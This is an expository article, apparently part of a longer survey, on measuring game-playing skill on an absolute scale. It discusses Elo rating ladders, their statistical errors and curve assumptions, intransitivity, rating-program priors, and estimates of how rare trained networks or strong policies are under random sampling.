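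Their program instead uses Wang–Landau sampling, moving randomly among the settings by changing a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each error count, and the larger the estimate for a count, the less likely the program is to move to a setting with that count. Each visit raises the estimate for the count visited. After enough visits, the program spends equal time at every count, and the estimates are in the right proportion to one another.

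The program estimates only the proportions between counts, so the counts might all be too large by the same factor. Mele and colleagues remove this uncertainty by covering the whole range of errors and requiring the counts to add up to 2^N, the total number of settings for N weights. This gives every level an absolute rarity. The scale's fixed point is the set of all policies, which has a rarity of zero, and random play has no special role.

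In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used the same technique on networks with up to 151,862 weights that learned to classify small images. They split the range into overlapping pieces and explored each with a separate program. To join the pieces, they added a constant to each program's log counts so that neighbours agreed where they overlapped. This resembles a rating ladder, but neighbouring programs count the same networks in the overlap, so there is only one correct constant. The longest run took 645 hours and covered only networks that classified nearly all their training images correctly. Because it did not cover the full range, its counts are only relative.

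Their results also raise a problem for having sampled policies play the ladder. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, a typical random network that got all 30 right classified only 28.5 percent of new images correctly. Networks of the same design trained by gradually adjusting their weights averaged 58.7 percent. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 percent. Random policies that do well against a small field of opponents may likewise do much worse against other opponents than trained players with the same score. Their ratings and the fitted number of bits per point would then depend heavily on which ladder players they met. Pakman and colleagues found that the difference usually shrank as the training set grew, which suggests using as large and varied a field as possible.

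### The chance of drawing a trained network

The largest rarity estimated in this literature is for a small language model, Pythia 31M. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, put the chance of getting it by drawing random starting weights at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is a rarity of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits for each of its roughly 31 million weights.

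To obtain this figure, they started from the trained weights rather than drawing whole networks at random. They picked a random direction and measured how far they could move before the model's predictions changed by more than a small tolerance. They repeated this for many directions and used the distances to calculate the size of the region in which the model behaves almost the same. Finally, they found the probability that the starting distribution assigns to that region.

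The volume is hard to measure because a few directions allow much longer moves than the rest and account for nearly all of it. Suppose a 1000-dimensional stretched sphere extends 100 units along half of its axes and 1 unit along the others. Its volume is 10^1000 times that of a sphere of radius 1. A random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the edge to about 1.4 units, so a typical measurement gives a factor of only about 10^150. The average over all directions would be exact, but no realistic number of measurements would include the few long directions that account for most of the volume.

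Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by favouring directions in which the model's behaviour changes slowly. A general inequality guarantees that their method almost never overestimates the probability by much, but the method can underestimate it enormously. The figure of 1.2 billion bits is therefore close to a guaranteed upper limit for the rarity they were measuring, and nobody knows how far below it the true value lies.

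That rarity also differs from the one an absolute skill scale needs, because it covers only networks that behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M and lie in the same region of weights. It leaves out better networks and those that predict text equally well but make different mistakes. It also depends on the chosen tolerance. In the paper's tests, the probability was proportional to the tolerance raised to the power of half the number of weights, so a tolerance 100 times stricter would lower it by another factor of about 10^31,000,000.

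The estimated probability fell as training went on, steeply at first and then more smoothly. Researchers could estimate the same probability for successive versions of a chess or Go network and plot it against their ratings. This would show how specific each network's weights had become, but not how many other policies play equally well.

### Joining sampled rarity to a game's ratings

No research paper seems to have linked a rarity measured by sampling to a game's rating ladder, though someone may have tried it on a forum or blog. The closest is *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), which samples players to study the overall shape of games. It creates them with two standard search methods, varies how far they search to cover a range of strengths, and changes the random seed to get several players at each setting. The paper notes that this does not sample strategies uniformly.

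It then sorts the players into layers by strength. Within a layer, players tend to beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. In Go on a 3-by-3 board, the layers are largest at middling strength and smaller towards both ends, like a spinning top. This is some evidence that policies become rarer at the highest strengths. But nearly all random policies are far weaker than any program that searches, so the size of a layer doesn't show what share of all policies belongs to it.

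The older form of splitting would suit one part of the chess problem. A program could have a random mover play a deterministic engine, copy the games in which the random mover reaches an unusually good position, and continue each copy with new random moves. Repeating this at higher and higher thresholds would estimate the random mover's chance of winning, which equals the share of deterministic policies that beat the engine. If one game in ten passed each threshold, estimating a chance of 1 in 10^20 would take 20 stages. This direct measurement could be compared with the chained gap of about 3600 points, although it would still measure how rare it is to beat the engine rather than how rare it is to play as well as the engine does.

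## How errors at the lowest step affect the whole scale

The gap of about 3600 points between random play and the best programs, measured through a chain of intermediate players, can be wrong for several reasons. Chance in the match results causes the smallest error. The shape of the curve that converts scores into rating gaps and the choice of intermediate players both matter far more. A mistake in converting points to bits, by contrast, grows with every step up the scale.

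### Chance in the match results

Suppose two players meet N times without draws, and the stronger one wins a share p of the games. The standard error of p is sqrt(p(1 − p)/N). A small change in p changes the rating gap by 174/(p(1 − p)) times as much, where 174 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. So

standard error of the gap ≈ 174 / sqrt(N × p × (1 − p))

With 1000 games, the standard error of the estimated rating difference is 11 points for equal players, 19 for players 400 points apart, 55 for players 800 apart and 174 for players 1200 apart. The last figure is only a rough guide, because the weaker player should win about one game in the whole match and may easily win none. In Laskos's match, the 1623-point difference was estimated from seven draws in 40,000 games, the only games the weaker player did not lose.

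If the weaker player wins none of the N games, we can be 95 percent confident that its chance of winning is below 3/N, which means the rating gap is more than roughly 400 × log10(N/3) points. That is about 600 points after 100 games, 1400 after 10,000 and 2200 after a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of games without a win raises this lower limit by 400 points, but the results never set an upper limit.

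Schüle and Laskos argued about this in the 2012 thread where Blass imagined the resigning players. Laskos said that a player who has won five games out of five should expect to win 75 percent of future games, draw 12.5 percent and lose 12.5 percent. He assumed that every combination of win, draw and loss probabilities was equally likely before the match. The expected score is then 0.8125, which corresponds to a rating gap of 255 points. Schüle called this nonsense, and said that rating programs add "virtual draws" after a perfect score only so that they can print a number. Laskos's figure is a sensible bet on the next game, but if draws are impossible, the same reasoning gives six wins in seven, or 311 points. The 56-point difference comes entirely from the assumptions, since the five results are the same.

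Dailey gave the example of someone who loses 100 games in a row to a player 2000 points stronger. He thought it would take thousands of games to get even a rough idea of the weaker player's rating. By the Elo formula it would take far more, since the weaker player should win only one game in 100,000.

A ladder avoids such matches, but its builder has to choose the size of the steps. Small steps need many matches, while large ones waste most of the games on foregone conclusions. Let the ladder be L points long, with G games in total and equal steps of d points. There are L/d steps, each with G × d/L games. If the errors are independent, their squares add, and

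error of the whole ladder ≈ 174 × L / (d × sqrt(G × p × (1 − p)))

where p is the score that corresponds to a gap of d. Since L and G are fixed, the best step makes d × sqrt(p(1 − p)) as large as possible. Writing x for d/174 and setting the derivative to zero gives (x/2) × tanh(x/2) = 1, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The solution is x ≈ 2.40, which means steps of about 417 points and a score of 92 percent. The table shows how 10,000 games would measure a ladder of 3600 points.

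| Step in points | Number of steps | Games per step | Wins for the weaker player, per step | Error of the whole ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 278 | 100 | 130 |
| 200 | 18 | 556 | 133 | 73 |
| 300 | 12 | 833 | 126 | 58 |
| 400 | 9 | 1111 | 101 | 54 |
| 600 | 6 | 1667 | 51 | 60 |
| 900 | 4 | 2500 | 14 | 93 |
| 1200 | 3 | 3333 | 3 | 165 |

Step size hardly matters between 300 and 600 points, but a ladder of 200-point steps needs about 18,000 games to match the precision that 400-point steps reach with 10,000.

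A small fault in the programs distorts the scale more than chance does. If the stronger player in every match forfeits 1 percent of its games, a 400-point step appears as 382 points. Nine such steps add up to 3435 points instead of 3600, and the shortfall of 165 is three times the scale's sampling error. Muller's 100-point steps are no more accurate here, because the fault affects all 36 of them and the total is 3427. Playing more games would not bring either total closer to 3600.

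### The shape of the curve

Arpad Elo's original model differed slightly from the formula in use today. Lichess explains Elo's model with decks of cards. A player rated 1600 draws from a deck of mostly 1600s with a few 1400s and 1800s, and the opponent draws from another deck. The higher card wins. Elo assumed the cards follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The Gumbel curves in Berg's account give the logistic formula instead.

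The logistic and normal models are almost impossible to tell apart over small gaps. If every player on a ladder scores 64 percent against the one below, each step is 100 points by the logistic formula. Under the normal model, the same score puts the stronger player ahead by 0.358 standard deviations of the difference between two performances. The leads add up over many steps in both models, but the totals imply very different chances of an upset.

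| Steps apart | Weaker player's chance, logistic | Weaker player's chance, normal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0% | 23.7% |
| 4 | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| 8 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 480 |
| 12 | 1 in 1000 | 1 in 118,000 |
| 36 | 1 in 10^9 | 2 in 10^38 |

For players two steps apart, detecting the difference between the two models' predictions would take about 50,000 games. At 36 steps, the weaker player has to make up 12.9 standard deviations under the normal model, and the predictions differ by a factor of nearly 10^29. When a random mover plays a deterministic program in a game without draws, its chance of winning equals the share of policies that beat the program. The rarity of beating the program would therefore be 125 bits under the normal model and 30 bits under the other, even though both use the same results for every step of the ladder.

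Matches between players eight steps apart can distinguish the models, since the weaker player should win about 20 of 2000 games under one model and about 4 under the other. Laskos found that the logistic curve fitted engines with reduced searches over a range of 1400 points, but Muller doubted that it would fit engines weakened in other ways. Nobody has tested either curve over the whole distance in a direct match.

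If the assumed curve is wrong, the length of the scale depends on how its builder spaced the players. Suppose performances are normally distributed, but the builder calculates every gap with the logistic formula. The top and bottom players would be 3600 points apart when measured in 36 equal steps, 3910 in nine and about 5120 in four. A direct match between them would give about 15,000, if anyone could play enough games.

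A respondent to Shankar Sivarajan's LessWrong question about random play sees no particular reason for results between very unequal players to follow the tail of the logistic curve. If upsets are rarer or more common than the curve predicts, the rating measured for random play depends on which players fill the gap above it, how many there are and how far apart they stand. The respondent also describes a problem at the top of the scale, where nearly perfect programs make few mistakes but always the same ones. On the 9-by-9 Go server, the respondent saw a program settle a couple of hundred points below a retired one that it should at least have equalled, because the two had faced different opponents.

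### When gaps do not add

The logistic and normal models both assume that one number describes a player's strength. This assumption can fail even when the players have a clear order. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) distinguishes a transitive game, where A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, from an additive one, where the gaps also add up. It gives a family of transitive three-player games that Elo can rank wrongly. For instance, suppose A wins 55 percent of games against each of the others, while B wins 95 percent against C. A is the best player, since it beats both others. But if everyone plays equally often, B scores more points, so the Elo fit puts B 77 points above A and predicts that A will score 39 percent against B. If B always beats C, A needs to win more than two thirds of its games against each opponent before the fit puts it first.

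The mater and the capturer, the two simple chess players, caused the same problem. Bertrand and colleagues' remedy is to give each player two numbers, a strength and a consistency. The gap between two players is then the difference between their strengths, multiplied by both consistencies. One fit to the million-game matches looks like this:

| Player | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 0 | 1 |
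| Mater | 45.25 | 4 |
| Capturer | 55.41 | 1.083 |

These numbers reproduce all three measured gaps (181, 60 and 44 points) and rank the capturer first, in agreement with its match against the mater. But this fit doesn't test the model, because two numbers per player can match any three gaps in a transitive game, and many other values would fit these gaps just as well. A player's distance from random play also no longer has a single meaning, because it now depends on both players' strength and consistency.

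Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the results in a collection of games and predicted them from the rest. On average, the two-number model predicted better than Elo, especially in games with many cycles. They also used more than 4.7 million Lichess games between strong players. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, chess was fully transitive under the model. StarCraft, a computer war game, looked less transitive even with 200 meetings per pair. But all the Lichess players were rated 2200 or higher, so the chess result is not evidence about the bottom of the scale.

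Rating players on more skills does not necessarily help. In *All of polytope's Comments + Replies*, a collection of LessWrong comments, KataGo's main developer, polytope, examined a proposal to describe each player by a list of skills. If every game weights the skills in the same way, the weighted total is one number per player, and the gaps between players add as before. Describing players who do unusually well or badly against particular opponents almost certainly takes several numbers that combine differently depending on the opponent.

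*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that even with unlimited games, the final ratings depend on who plays whom if the true gaps do not add. The proof uses schedules in which only one chain of matches connects any two players. Each rating difference is then the sum of the gaps along that chain, and where the gaps don't add, a different chain gives a different sum.

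A rating ladder is this kind of schedule. When the mater links the other two players, the capturer is rated 225. When the capturer links them, it is rated 60 and the mater 16. Each set of ratings perfectly fits every match on its own ladder. If a schedule mixes all three pairings, the capturer's rating can fall anywhere from 60 to 225, depending on how often each pair meets.

Hamilton and colleagues also proved that every fixed schedule connecting all the players has exactly one set of final ratings, so the fact that ratings settle doesn't show that the gaps between steps can be added together. Matches between players two or more steps apart are a better check, because their results can differ from what the ladder predicts.

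### Where the cycles are

Cycles are the extreme case, since no order of players can agree with all the results. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* argues that cycles are most common at middling strength, partly by proving that very long ones exist. In the proof, each player has a number and encodes it in its early moves. Both players then look up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win, and play accordingly. In Go, each player can place stones on its own half of the board, which has 180 points. The order of the stones can carry about 1000 bits, and the intended loser can then resign. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 players in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Even in noughts and crosses, the moves can carry 5.58 bits, enough for 47 players with any pattern of results.

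People would write such players only to prove a point, but they are legitimate policies, so a scale meant to cover all policies has to place them. The paper puts them in the thick middle of the spinning top because they aren't particularly trying to win or to lose. Most randomly drawn policies aren't either, so the junction with random play is probably in a region with many cycles, unlike the top of the ladder, which has few.

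The experiments fit the predicted shape but do not settle this point. They covered nine games, typically with about 1000 players each. Some players searched for ways to lose, but none played at random. Bertrand and colleagues later analysed results from the same collection and found that the Go players were mostly transitive, unlike those in Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields.

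Bridge players can stretch a scale even without cycles. A contributor to *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, a discussion on a Go forum, imagined a ladder of some 200 players leading up to perfect play, each at least 400 points stronger than the one before, which would make the ladder 80,000 points long. The same discussion put Leela Zero at 16,000 points above random play on its own self-play scale. The contributor thought that human ratings are compressed because people vary their play, while programs are more predictable. If two programs never vary their play, a tiny improvement to one can turn all its losses to the other into wins, so a change that affects very few positions can add hundreds of points to the ladder.

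### Assumptions inside the rating program

Many rating programs handle one-sided results with a prior, an assumption about the ratings that applies before any games. Coulom explains in *Bayesian Elo Rating* that his program Bayeselo assumes players are more likely to be close together than far apart, so a large gap requires more evidence. Bayeselo puts the winner 82 points ahead after one win in one game and 338 points ahead after ten wins in ten games. An older program, EloStat, gives 600 points in both cases.

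Bayeselo's prior works like a few imaginary draws added to the results. *ELOStat, Ordo, and Bayeselo*, a TalkChess thread, lists the default as two draws. Bayeselo treats a draw as roughly equivalent to one win and one loss, so a 10–0 match becomes something like 12–2. That score corresponds to a rating difference of 311 points, close to the 338 that Bayeselo calculates.

A rough calculation shows the error that comes from directly linking two players who are too far apart in strength. If their true gap is 1000 points, the weaker player will most likely lose all of 100 games. The prior's imaginary draws turn that 100–0 score into 102–2, which gives an estimated gap of 683 points, almost a third too small. After 1000 straight losses the estimate would be 1080 points, and after a million it would be 2280, whatever the true gap. On a ladder of nine 400-point steps with 1111 games each, the prior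 reduces the estimate by only about 3 points per step, or 28 in total.

Muller and Miguel Ballicora disagreed in *EloStat, Bayeselo and Ordo* about whether it is a flaw that the same percentage score gives different ratings after different numbers of games. Ballicora argued that 3 points out of 4 and 300 out of 400 should give the same rating, with a larger error for the shorter match. Muller replied that a score of 3 out of 4 is usually partly luck. If all winning chances are equally likely beforehand, the average chance after three wins and a loss is 2/3 rather than 3/4. Laskos pointed out that this effect almost disappears after 90 games, so it could not explain the larger differences he had seen between 90 and 360 games.

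Users can switch the prior off. In *Derivation of bayeselo formula*, Coulom said he thought having one should always be better, though other values might suit other data, since he had tuned the default on games from one tournament series. The prior assumes that players are probably close in strength, which is useful for predicting games between ordinary engines but poorly suited to measuring the distance to random play, where the assumption is known to be false.

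Bayeselo can also give smaller gaps than the plain Elo formula when there are enough games that the prior no longer matters. *BayesianElo or Ordo?* gives the example of a 76 percent score with 48 percent draws. Bayeselo puts the gap at 158 points after 1000 games and 160 after 10,000, while the plain formula gives 200. Much of the difference comes from how Bayeselo treats draws. Rating methods can differ far more when the data are poor, as with the 568-point disagreement over ELF OpenGo on the Go server.

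A contributor to *Ordo vs. Bayeselo* objected to calling Bayeselo's smaller numbers "compression". The contributor argued that rating lists routinely apply an offset, which moves the zero, and should also apply a scale factor, which sets the size of a point. On this view, complaining about an unscaled list makes no more sense than complaining about a list that starts at 1500. The objection is fair for a list used on its own, but anyone who converts points to bits has to know the size of the list's points.

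### A wrong zero and a wrong conversion

Misplacing the random mover on the scale changes predictions only for its own games, because a predicted score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. If Hair's merged list placed the random mover 200 points too high, Houdini would be 3320 points above random play instead of 3120, but its expected score against Stockfish would still be 65 percent. Even if Muller is right that thousands of points separate random movers from searching engines, correcting the list would not change predictions for games between searching engines.

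The choice of zero matters if a rule uses ratios of ratings. In nionita's thread, a contributor called tysen2k suggested choosing the zero so that a handicap multiplies ratings by a constant. After subtracting about 425 from current ratings, he found that a player who starts without a knight is evenly matched with an opponent when rated about 1.43 times as high. On that scale, a player rated 1430 could give up a knight and be evenly matched with one rated 1000, and a player rated 2860 could do the same against one rated 2000. Handicap results determine this zero, and if it moved, the ratio would no longer be constant. Nobody has shown that random play lies at the zero of any such rule.

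Converting ratings to rarities requires the rarity at the junction and a rate in bits per point. If the rarity at the junction is wrong, every rarity is wrong by the same number of bits. An error in the rate is multiplied by the number of points above the junction. The table compares three mistakes. The true rate is one bit per 120 points in the first two cases and one bit per 60 points in the third.

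| Mistake | Error 600 points up | Error 1800 points up | Error 3600 points up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ladder starts 200 points too high or too low | 1.7 bits | 1.7 bits | 1.7 bits |
| The step used to find the rate measures 213 points instead of 200 | 0.3 bits | 0.9 bits | 1.8 bits |
| The builder uses one bit per 120 points instead of one per 60 | 5 bits | 15 bits | 30 bits |

A 200-point step measured over 1000 games ordinarily has a standard error of 13 points. If that step is only one of many on the ladder, this adds about 0.1 bits of error to the rarity of a player at the top. If the builder also uses the step to find the rate of bits per rating point, the error in that player's rarity is 1.8 bits.

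Errors in counting policies grow in the same way. In the game of 20 answers, having only 13 policies at the upper sampled level caused an error of about 1 bit 300 points above that level. At 3600 points above it, the error would be 7.6 bits. More samples would reduce this error, but not the error that arises when the number of bits per point changes with height. If that number rises steadily, the error of a straight line grows with the square of the height.

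None of this counts against random play as a conventional zero for weak programs. Niculae Ionita, who started the discussion of an absolute scale, argued that people writing new engines would benefit from a standard weak opponent, because a bug that cost an engine games against it would show up at once. He also thought people testing new learning methods, which often play badly at first, could use it to compare their results. In sje's thread, Dailey thought the benchmark was useful too, as long as the tester defines precisely what it measures.

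Programs near the bottom of the scale are easy to measure directly against random play. The tester fixes the starting positions, the rules for draws and forfeits, and the number of games. A program that scores 90 percent over 1000 games without draws is 382 points above random play, give or take 18, and one that scores 95 percent is 511 points above it, give or take 25. Testers can repeat either match years later on different machines without using any other program on a rating list. They would still have to play the two programs against each other to find out which is stronger.
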